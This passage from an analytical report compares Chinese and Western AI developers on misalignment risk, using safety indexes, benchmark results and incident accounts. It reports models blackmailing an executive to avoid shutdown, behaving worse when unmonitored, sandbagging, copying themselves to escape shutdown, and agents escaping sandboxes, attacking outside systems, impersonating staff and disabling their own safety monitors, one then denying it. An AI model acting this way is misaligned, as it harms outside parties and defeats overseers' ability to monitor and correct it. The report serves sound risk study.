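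It is also unclear who inside these companies could enforce a threshold. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody at the company has a defined duty to act on them. Most frameworks also describe their thresholds in words rather than numbers, so people can disagree about whether a model close to a threshold has crossed it.

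In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Their conditions were that several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stop at the same time and under identical terms that others could verify.

These changes narrow the difference between the two groups. Few Chinese companies ever promised to pause, and the leading Western companies now promise to do so mainly when pausing would do little to weaken their competitive position. A Western framework without a firm pause pledge is still useful because it commits the company to look for particular dangers and usually to publish what it finds, but it gives much less assurance about what the company would do after finding one.

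### Whether disclosure reflects care

Chinese companies do more testing than they publish. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out the first approvals. The process has since become more like registration, but the required tests still take many hours of staff time, the overwhelming majority of it spent on political and social content. So these companies can carry out demanding tests when the government wants them, but the current tests give them little practice at finding misalignment.

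The index also measures some kinds of disclosure that suit Western companies. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has reported to a transparency scheme run by the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. Two others cover the EU code and the institute's own survey. The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain. It acknowledged that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary pledges partly because they deal with their regulators in other ways. It also acknowledged that it isn't obvious whether a company is more likely to follow its own pledge or a draft government standard.

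This objection explains only part of the gap. Nothing about the Chinese system prevents DeepSeek from adding a page of deception tests to its technical reports, which are otherwise detailed. SemiAnalysis required only a specific result for a named model, not a Western format.

Mistral, which publishes model weights as the leading Chinese companies do, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls that suit them. This is a fair response to some of the marks for safeguards, since anyone with the weights can remove them, but it doesn't justify skipping tests. A company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so an open-weight developer has, if anything, more reason to test before release.

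A company's silence is still weaker evidence of carelessness in China than in the West, because a careful Chinese company is under less pressure to publish. Invented numbers make the point. Suppose half the companies in each region test seriously for misalignment, and that those which don't test publish nothing. If 60 percent of the serious testers publish in the West but only 10 percent do in China, then:

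**chance that a silent Western company tests = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%**

**chance that a silent Chinese company tests = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%**

Not publishing dangerous-capability tests greatly lowers the estimated chance that a Western company ran them, but barely changes the estimate for a Chinese company. By the same reasoning, Mistral's silence is more worrying than DeepSeek's because Mistral faces European pressure to disclose. The real publication rates are unknown, but a norm of secrecy would have to be very strong to explain why no major Chinese developer has published a full set of these tests.

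Disclosure can also make a company look more careful than it is. American companies published fuller frameworks as deadlines in California and the EU approached, so some of their apparent care is legal compliance. The index scores don't reliably predict how models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a 63 percent rate of cheating on tasks for a Google model and 51 percent for an xAI model, though Google's index score is three times xAI's.

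Executives' statements are an even less reliable guide. In October 2025, a large coalition called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Zhang Peng of Z.ai was the only chief executive of a company in the index to sign. Less than a year later, Z.ai was raising money for a self-training system. A critic of American labs could similarly point to leaders who warn of catastrophe and continue to build AI.

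### The inference for misalignment

If only the first system able to escape matters, Mistral's poor score is nearly irrelevant, because Mistral is unlikely to build that system. In that case, the relevant comparison is between the leading American and Chinese labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32 in the index, about three times the Chinese average. This gap supports the premise more strongly than the regional averages do. If every dangerous system matters, xAI and Meta count as well, which makes the West look less careful.

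A company that scores three times as high does not necessarily have a third of the risk, because the grades cover privacy, governance and military contracts as well as the tests that could reveal a misaligned model. In existential safety, the gap is only between an F and a D or D+. Testing also reduces risk only if the tests work and the company acts on bad results. A model might hide its aims from Anthropic's evaluators too, and the company no longer firmly promises to stop if they find something alarming.

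If a leading Chinese developer trained a model with a dangerous unintended aim, it would probably be less likely than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to discover the problem before release, because it has given no sign of looking as hard. That would raise both the chance that the released system is misaligned, since a company can't retrain a model to remove a fault it hasn't found, and the chance that nobody stops the system in time. Company practices are much weaker evidence about how often training produces such aims, which researchers have to study in the models themselves.

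## How Chinese and Western models behave in tests

Published tests only weakly support the premise that Chinese models are worse aligned than Western ones. Anthropic's models beat every Chinese model in some tests, but models from Google and xAI often do about as badly as those from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The clearest gap is in safeguards, which are mainly evidence about misuse, not misalignment.

Safeguard tests measure whether an outsider can make a model misbehave, for instance by asking it for help with a cyberattack. Propensity tests measure whether a model misbehaves without being told to, for instance by lying to its operator. Only propensity bears directly on misalignment, but it is hard to isolate. Researchers usually have to give a model some reason to misbehave before it does so often enough to measure, and the stronger that reason is, the more the test measures obedience instead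 of propensity.

### Whether outsiders can make the models misbehave

In 2025, CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. The DeepSeek agents were easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and leaking login details, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

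In the competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model, including the American ones. Attempts succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the more capable models were not always harder to hijack.

By July 2026, the results for Chinese models were mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and none worked. Against new attacks developed by an automated system, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

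GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones.

Part of this gap comes from the way CAISI ran the test. It tested GLM-5.2 without any of the filters that Z.ai may add to its own service, while it tested the American models with all the filters of their public versions. This comparison is realistic for a company choosing between a downloaded model and a commercial service, but it is less useful for judging how well each developer trained its model.

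Even a fair test of safeguards would reveal little about whether a model has misaligned aims, because a hijacked agent is only following the wrong person's instructions. Weak safeguards still matter indirectly, because they suggest that the developer put less effort into shaping the model's behaviour, and because a misaligned system could hijack poorly protected agents just as a criminal could.

### Honesty under pressure

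The most widely used comparison of honesty is a benchmark called MASK. It first asks a neutral question to establish what the model treats as true, then raises the same matter in a situation that encourages a false answer. The score is the share of cases in which the two answers agree:

**honesty = matching answers / cases in which both answers are clear**

A model can be honest and wrong, because it only has to be consistent.

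In late 2025, Concordia AI launched a platform to monitor about 50 models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Only four models scored above 80 on MASK, and 30 percent scored below 50.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which accompanied the lab's framework, reports results by model. The table shows some of them, in percent.

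| Model | Developer | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 93.5 | 85.4 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 79.5 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 70.6 | 68.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 64.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 50.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 48.7 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 48.0 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 45.2 | 67.4 |

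Across the full set, Chinese models average 52 and Western models 64. Without Anthropic's models, the Western average falls to 58, which halves the gap. OpenAI's two models score almost 30 points apart, so the choice of model can matter more than its developer's country or even the developer itself.

MASK only partly tests a model's propensity to lie, because its prompts pressure the model to do so. A model that lies when its operator wants it to may be doing what it was built to do. It would still be a poor source of information for anyone trying to oversee it, which is why Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control.

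Concordia also combines capability and safety scores into a risk index for each danger. Over the year to late 2025, the highest score on its loss-of-control index rose by 50 percent, more than for hacking, biology or chemistry. Scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low, while those for xAI's Grok rose sharply. Such an index can rise because models have become more capable, even if they are no less honest than before.

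In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This may be because developers work on what customers and regulators notice. The main finding covers frontier models in general, so it does not support the claim that Chinese models are worse.

### Behaviour when nobody seems to be watching

A misaligned model might behave well only when observed. Shanghai AI Lab tested for this by telling models that safety rules could hold back their capabilities, then labelling each conversation as monitored or unmonitored. In multi-turn conversations, DeepSeek-R1 complied with 13 percent of harmful requests when labelled monitored and 35 percent when labelled unmonitored. No other model's rate was more than six points higher in unmonitored conversations, and GPT-4o's was 18 points lower.

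This is the worst result for a Chinese model in the study, but it held up less well elsewhere. In the single-message version, the printed total for R1 does not match its results by request type, which imply a gap of only 12 or 13 points. In another experiment, where models judged whether their own answers were safe, R1 showed no sign of gaming the monitored condition. DeepSeek's other model, V3, did no worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash in the longer conversations.

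The laboratory also tested sandbagging by telling models to get a chosen share of exam questions right, such as 25 percent. When the target was below their normal score, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed it by an average of 11 to 13 points, while QwQ-32B missed by 56. The study treats a small miss as a sign of danger, but a model that underperforms on request is following instructions. The test therefore shows which models could hide their abilities, but not whether they would do so unasked.

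### Copying themselves to stay running

In the laboratory's 2025 test of self-replication, each model managed an online service that became overloaded. The instructions did not mention copying, though starting more copies of the service is a normal response to overload. Alibaba's Qwen models posed the greatest risk of copying without restraint.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's updated report, describes a more threatening version of the situation. An automatic process kept shutting down copies of the model, which had orders to keep its service available. The model could reliably keep the service available only by setting up a separate deployment that the process did not touch. The table shows how often selected models took each step, in percent.

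| Model | Started a new copy | Escaped to a separate deployment | Aimed for more than three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 0 | 0 |

These figures do not show Western models to be safer. Claude models escaped at least as readily as most Chinese models, and R1, which had done very badly in the monitoring test, almost never copied itself.

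The word "escape" overstates the behaviour. The model was told to keep the service running, and the researchers counted the separate deployment as the correct solution. The closed models' weights stayed on their developers' servers, so a new "copy" of Claude was another program calling the same model over the internet. The excess copies are better evidence of a fault, because the task did not require them.

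A 2025 Anthropic test came closer to measuring unprompted sabotage. It gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email, where each could discover that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The scenario was contrived and left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, but the results still count against any simple claim that Chinese models are more likely to resist shutdown.

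### Agents that learn bad habits

Liu and colleagues also studied what happens when agents learn from their own past work, as automated AI researchers would. They gave 11 models records of earlier actions and the feedback on them, then a new request in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. For example, a model whose records showed that customers had liked refunds might start offering unauthorised ones. Another AI model judged whether each answer was safe.

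The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for selected models, averaged over the four fields. For the last column, the instructions also included a safety reminder.

| Model | Without past records | With past records | With records and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 62.5 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 15 | 65 | 65 |
| Qwen3-Max | 12.5 | 72.5 | 70 |
| Grok 4 | 12.5 | 75 | 57.5 |
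| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20 | 80 | 52.5 |

Only Claude avoided the problem. With past records, the other three Western models averaged 72 percent and the seven Chinese models averaged 74 percent, which is no real difference. Each model was tested on only 40 cases, so a score near 70 percent has a standard error of about seven points, and the ranking of the models other than Claude means little.

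A regional difference appeared when the researchers added the reminder. The average fell to 43 percent for the Western models other than Claude, but only to 65 percent for the Chinese models.

A larger experiment, with 371 cases, gave a similar result. Agents searched online for software and found code with malicious content. Before any warning, every model used the code in more than 80 percent of cases. After a warning to be careful with outside code, the rate fell to 3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude, and to 21 percent for GPT-5.2. It stayed between 60 and 89 percent for the six Chinese models tested, and at 70 percent for Grok 4.

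This is some of the better evidence for the premise. A developer would want to correct an agent by telling it what to do differently, and models from the three leading Western labs responded to such instructions far more reliably. The evidence is still indirect because the malicious code came from an outsider, and a model that ignores a warning may be careless or less able to spot the danger rather than misaligned.

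### Whether censorship teaches deception

Some people argue that Chinese rules on speech make models deceptive. A model learns about the Tiananmen Square crackdown from its training text. If its developer then trains it to deny what happened, the model learns to contradict that information, and it might become deceptive on other subjects too.

This is plausible given research on emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Liu and colleagues trained four open-weight models, three Chinese and one from Google (Gemma 3), on wrong answers about code, mathematics or medicine. All four became more dishonest on unrelated questions. Subtle errors sometimes did as much damage as severe ones.

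When only 1 percent of the training data consisted of wrong medical answers, dishonesty rose by roughly 30 points in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24 points in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. In a related experiment, training on conversations that biased users had rated highly also made models more dishonest. A developer could therefore make a model dishonest without meaning to teach it any falsehoods.

None of these experiments tested censorship. Refusing to discuss politics also differs from giving a false medical answer because it doesn't require lying. China's required assessment mainly rewards refusals, but developers may also train models to repeat official claims, and the mechanism is more likely to apply to that training.

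The closest direct evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike. It reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously flawed code up to 50 percent more often when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects unrelated to the programming task, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested emergent misalignment as one explanation. The model may also have learned to associate those words with hostile text, and the result does not show intent to deceive.

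On MASK, a test of honesty, DeepSeek-R1 scored only one point below Gemini 2.5 Flash and three below GPT-4o. These small gaps make it unlikely that censorship makes Chinese models much more deceptive on ordinary questions, though the many other differences in training could hide a small effect.

In a better test, researchers would train one copy of a model to deny politically sensitive facts and another copy to decline an equal number of harmless questions, then compare the two copies' honesty on unrelated subjects.

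### What distillation passes on

Distillation could make Chinese models safer. If a developer trains its model on Claude's answers, the model might learn Claude's honesty along with its programming skill. It might also learn faults, such as passing coding tests with tricks that don't solve the actual problem.

Developers who train a new model on an existing model's answers choose which answers to collect, and a lab trying to catch up mostly wants examples of coding, reasoning and tool use. Those examples would contain little about how to behave when an operator asks the model to lie or orders a shutdown. The new model could therefore gain much of the original's ability without learning its behaviour in the rare situations that matter most for misalignment.

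Traits can also pass between models through training data that doesn't mention them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model with a preference for owls could pass it on through seemingly unrelated lists of numbers. Misalignment could spread in a similar way. But the effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. Leading Chinese labs usually pre-train their own base models, so their models would be unlikely to inherit hidden traits from Claude or GPT.

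In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek of distilling Claude on a large scale. In the experiment with past records, Moonshot's Kimi K2 gave unsafe answers in 65 percent of cases and MiniMax-M2.1 in 75 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none. Distillation had evidently not given the two Chinese models Claude's restraint. But nobody outside the companies knows how much Claude data went into those versions, so the comparison cannot show what heavier distillation would do.

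Nobody has yet shown whether distillation makes Chinese models better or worse aligned overall. If it does pass on some good behaviour, stronger defences against distillation would slow Chinese labs but also deprive their models of that behaviour.

### Why a safer score may not mean a safer model

A more capable model may score worse on these tests because it can carry out a deception that a weaker model would fail at, or better because it recognises the test and behaves well.

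A simple formula combines the two effects. Let a be the chance that a model would attempt some harmful action if it thought the situation was real, c the chance that it is able to carry the action out, and t the chance that it recognises the test and behaves. Then

**measured rate = a × c × (1 − t)**

In real use, models have no test to recognise, so the rate is a × c. The three models in the table are invented and have the same propensity.

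| Invented model | a | c | t | Measured in the test | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Medium | 10% | 80% | 10% | 7.2% | 8% |
| Strong | 10% | 100% | 80% | 2% | 10% |

The medium model looks worst in the test. The strong model looks as safe as the weak one but is five times as dangerous. If the leading Western model is the strong one and a Chinese model several months behind is the medium one, the test would wrongly favour the Western model. If the Chinese model is the weak one and the Western model is the medium one, the Western model would look worse even though its propensity to misbehave is no higher.

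Both TC260 and Bengio and colleagues report that models are learning to recognise safety tests. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where its output described the situation as real, but in 7 percent of those where its output described it as a test. A model's output may not reveal what drives its behaviour, but a difference that large could reverse a ranking of models.

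Some safety tests also give models worse scores for being more capable. In one experiment, Shanghai AI Lab recruited 8,913 people and told models to change the participants' minds on subjects such as nuclear energy. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 63 percent of conversations and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 41 percent, so Claude received the worse safety score. The models were following instructions, so the experiment didn't test whether either would manipulate people without being told to.

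Differences in the models' age and size also distort the comparison. The 2025 study compared Claude Sonnet 4, then two months old, with Qwen2.5 models from the previous year, some small enough to run on a single processor. The self-replication results published in February 2026 also came from models that newer versions had already replaced. Researchers would need to compare models of similar capability and age, which is difficult when one country's models trail the other's by months.

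Missing filters affect safeguard tests most, but they can also make propensity harder to measure. Shanghai AI Lab acknowledges that developers of closed models may add hidden safety layers to the services researchers use to access their models. A good score may then be partly due to those layers rather than the model itself.

Evaluators also have their own interests. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, Shanghai AI Lab is state-backed and builds models, and Anthropic compares its rivals' models with ones it sells. Results that go against an evaluator's interest deserve extra weight. For example, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, Shanghai AI Lab gave Claude its highest honesty score, and Anthropic's own model tied for the highest blackmail rate in the results above.

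Unequal access also biases the evidence, because researchers find more at companies that let them study their models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. It covered no Chinese developer, so this evidence of misalignment concerns Western models partly because Western companies gave researchers access.

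## Incidents in training and testing

AI agents have exceeded the limits set for them during training or testing at both Chinese and American developers. In the most harmful known cases, agents from the American labs OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers. Nobody has reported comparable damage by a Chinese agent. This difference is poor evidence about which country's agents misbehave more often, because American labs run more capable agents and disclose more of their failures.

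### ROME, Kimi K3 and Tencent's agents

ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, is the best-documented Chinese case. A team linked to Alibaba built it on the company's Qwen3 and trained it mainly on programming tasks. It has about 30 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. According to the team's report, *Let It Flow*, the agent also probed internal networks. The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team first learned of them from the cloud firewall, not from its training measurements.

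The team then searched all its logs for similar behaviour. It built a system that hides hazards in ordinary tasks, such as a chance to finish faster by changing protected files, and trained the model on examples of agents that avoided them. It also wrote that current models remain "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". The disclosure was frank but filled only about a page of a long technical report from December 2025, and drew wide notice only in March 2026.

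The facts of an incident involving Moonshot's Kimi K3 are in dispute. Frontier Security, an American startup, was testing the model on defensive cybersecurity tasks and expected the test environment to block internet access. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model found an open connection to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then downloaded the benchmark's files and searched them for the answers.

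Frontier described this as specification gaming, pursuing the score instead of doing the task as intended. Its chief executive told WIRED that the model seemed to lack "internal guardrails". Frontier had built the environment with Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI, and blamed a leak in it. UK AISI called the firm's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users are responsible for configuring the software.

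Other accounts blurred this distinction. *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, described the sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) as the British government's. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, placed the test in the UK. Moonshot did not immediately comment.

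Kimi K3 used a route that Frontier had left open by accident, so the test does not show that the model would have broken through a closed one. The test also does not show that Kimi K3 has less restraint than American models. According to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had left their test environments through similar configuration errors. To support its claim about guardrails, Frontier would have to run American models in the same environment with the same instructions.

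Tencent's case involved a Chinese operator, but the model may not have been Chinese. Between September 28 and October 8, 2026, agents on servers linked to Tencent Cloud repeatedly tried to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. According to *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, the agents were looking for details such as the most-used entrances to parks, museums and zoos. When Amap blocked their routine requests, they tried to get around the restriction, sometimes with other people's access keys. Most of the 2,818 recorded attempts failed, but a few returned data such as visitor numbers for Chengdu Zoo.

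The research group Swarmchasers discovered the activity and published its findings on October 14. Two days later, Tencent confirmed that agents it used to evaluate third-party models had shown unintended browsing behaviour. It said its own Hunyuan models were not the source and that it was strengthening network controls and monitoring.

Reuters reported that this was apparently the first such incident a major Chinese company had acknowledged. That is true only if ROME is excluded on the grounds that a research team disclosed it, rather than Alibaba itself.

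An earlier Reuters review of more than 200 documents, published in The Straits Times as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, found no evidence that Chinese agents had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. ROME came close to escaping when it opened a channel to an outside address, but nothing suggests that the model itself left the training servers.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google

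In July 2026, OpenAI gave a group of agents hacking tests. The agents broke out of their environment and, between July 11 and 13, got into Hugging Face's production systems, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems. KQED reports that the agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The day before OpenAI announced its role in the attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from a sandbox.

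METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, but according to other accounts they were looking for the answers. OpenAI said the actions were unintended and resulted from the models' attempts to solve the tests.

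The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. This makes the case the closest to loss of control in either country, although OpenAI regained control. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites that summer.

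Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. In each, testers had mistakenly left a model connected to the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation:

- Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 got into a third party's system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.
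- An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

The Opus 4.7 incident caused real damage, but it may have been closer to a mistake than to misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense, since the model may have believed that it was attacking its assigned target. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the package in the Mythos 5 incident ran on 15 systems. It dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April, at least three months before Anthropic disclosed them.

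Meta also reported that one of its models had left a test environment. Engadget attributes that case, and similar ones at Anthropic and OpenAI, to an error by Irregular, an evaluation company that all three had used. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes further cases that OpenAI and UK AISI disclosed on a single day in August. One agent faked identities to plant malware, and another broke into a real website. Hindustan Times reports that UK AISI recorded 19 acts of social engineering (deceiving people to gain access or information) by models, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

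Two incidents in October are more directly relevant to misalignment because they happened during ordinary programming work, where nobody had asked for an attack. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off safety alerts meant for OpenAI's security team while fixing a testing system. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not done so.

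The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI did not know whether the models were following instructions too zealously or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The first explanation fits the Sol agent fairly well, since an alert is a kind of message. It fits the Astra agent less well because it does not explain that agent's denial.

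On November 18, OpenAI disclosed another case from a few weeks earlier. After an agent's context (the text a model can draw on while it works) was reset, the agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

In the case involving Google's model, an outside research company, Trajectory Labs, told agents to get the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. On October 20, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private records. Some posed as Epoch AI staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one.

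Epoch AI noticed the activity and opened a hotline where the agents could message its staff. In three hours it recorded 487 messages and 36,411 requests to its test page. These details come from andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of a BleepingComputer report, so they warrant some caution. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The agents' orders never to stop probably explain much of their persistence, but nobody had told them to break into a website or impersonate anyone.

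### The cases side by side

| Case | What the agents had to do | What they did | Who raised the alarm | Time until disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (China) | Programming tasks in training | Mined cryptocurrency, probed internal networks and opened an outside connection | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Unclear; published in December 2025 | The team added safety training |
| Kimi K3 (China) | A defensive cybersecurity test | Looked up the answers online | Frontier Security, the tester | About three weeks at most | Unclear |
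| Tencent (Chinese operator, third-party models) | Find facts about parks, museums and zoos | Tried to get around a map service's blocks | Swarmchasers | 6 days after the last recorded attempt | Tencent began tightening network controls and monitoring |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face (US) | Hacking tests | Broke out and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 3 days after the attack ended | OpenAI paused some training |
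| Anthropic, four cases (US) | Cybersecurity tests | Got into real systems, took or deleted data, and spread a malicious package | Unclear | At least three months for the earliest | Anthropic halted outside hacking tests |
| OpenAI's monitors (US) | Internal programming work | Switched off alerts or a monitor; one agent denied it | OpenAI | 17 and 14 days | OpenAI is still looking for the cause |
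| Trajectory Labs (US model, according to the company) | Get answers that did not exist | Probed Epoch AI's website and posed as its staff | Epoch AI | 27 days | The researchers moved the test to a copy of the site |

The American cases did more harm to outsiders than the Chinese ones. ROME mostly wasted its own developers' computing power, and Kimi K3 cheated on a test. American agents deleted a business's records and spread malware, and Reuters mentions another case in which one lodged a false homicide tip.

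The table shows no clear difference in how quickly the two sides disclosed incidents. The shortest delays came when a victim or an outside researcher published first. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes it as remarkable that loosely organised hobbyists, rather than the companies responsible, uncover so much of this behaviour.

ROME and the two agents that disabled monitoring are the best evidence of misalignment among these incidents. Most of the other cases began with an order to attack something, pass a hacking test or never give up, so it is harder to tell whether the behavior came from the model's propensities or its instructions. By this standard, Western labs and developers outside Western governance each have at least one serious case.

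### Why a count cannot settle the comparison

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on three things:

**reported incidents = incidents per agent-hour × agent-hours × share reported**

An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour. Only the first term measures how prone the agents are to misbehave. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented group | Agent-hours | Incidents per million agent-hours | Actual incidents | Share reported | Reported incidents |
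|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American labs | 50 million | 2 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Chinese labs | 5 million | 4 | 20 | 10% | 2 |

The American labs have 30 times as many reported incidents, but their agents misbehave half as often per hour, assuming the Chinese labs disclose a tenth of their incidents. If the Chinese labs instead disclosed half, their two reports would represent four incidents, or 0.8 per million agent-hours, which is less than half the American rate.

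Two reports are also too few for a reliable estimate. Even if we knew that the invented Chinese labs reported 10 percent of incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval for their incident rate would run from about 0.5 to 14 per million agent-hours. The American rate of two is well within that range.

The actual numbers of agent-hours are unknown. American labs have more computing power, so they can probably run many more agents. But Thorbecke notes that China has nearly 1,000 large language models and that its industry has put significantly more resources into agents. Chinese exposure may therefore be growing fast, although most of those models are unlikely to be powerful enough to break into anything.

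The risk in an hour of work also depends on the task. Several American incidents happened during hacking tests, some of which used models with deliberately lowered safeguards. An agent cannot escape from a test that a company never runs, so the count can make the companies that look hardest for dangerous abilities appear less safe. If a company skips the tests, its customers may be the ones who discover the problem.

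Huawei's Eric Xu raised the possibility that Chinese AI is not yet advanced enough to encounter these risks. If so, the small number of serious Chinese cases is partly a result of China's lag and will rise as China catches up. With a lag of six to nine months, Chinese agents should, in the first half of 2027, become as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. If similar incidents do not follow even though Chinese labs run such agents widely, the two main explanations would be better control and better concealment.

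Concealed incidents are hard to rule out. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because incidents "might not be publicly reported". Reuters also found that Chinese companies face less public scrutiny and have had no whistleblowers like those in the United States. Legal reporting duties also differ, and on both sides they exclude many incidents that cause no serious harm.

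American companies may also hide incidents. But the attack on Hugging Face had an outside victim that could publish its own account, which made it much harder for OpenAI to stay silent. When an agent misuses only its developer's own machines, as ROME mostly did, fewer outsiders can notice. Such incidents are therefore underreported in both countries.

Even with perfect reporting, it would be unclear what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, or as about 700 if each participating agent is counted separately. Almost all of the 2,818 recorded attempts by Tencent's agents were trivial. Several American cases apparently resulted from an error by one contractor, so they are not independent evidence about the companies that hired it. An incident database now lists the disputed Kimi K3 test as a straightforward escape.

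Trends in the count are hard to interpret for the same reasons. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days ending August 7, 2026, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Those 30 days include the attack on Hugging Face and the publicity that followed, so some of the increase may have come from people looking harder and reporting more.

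### Misbehaviour without a frontier model

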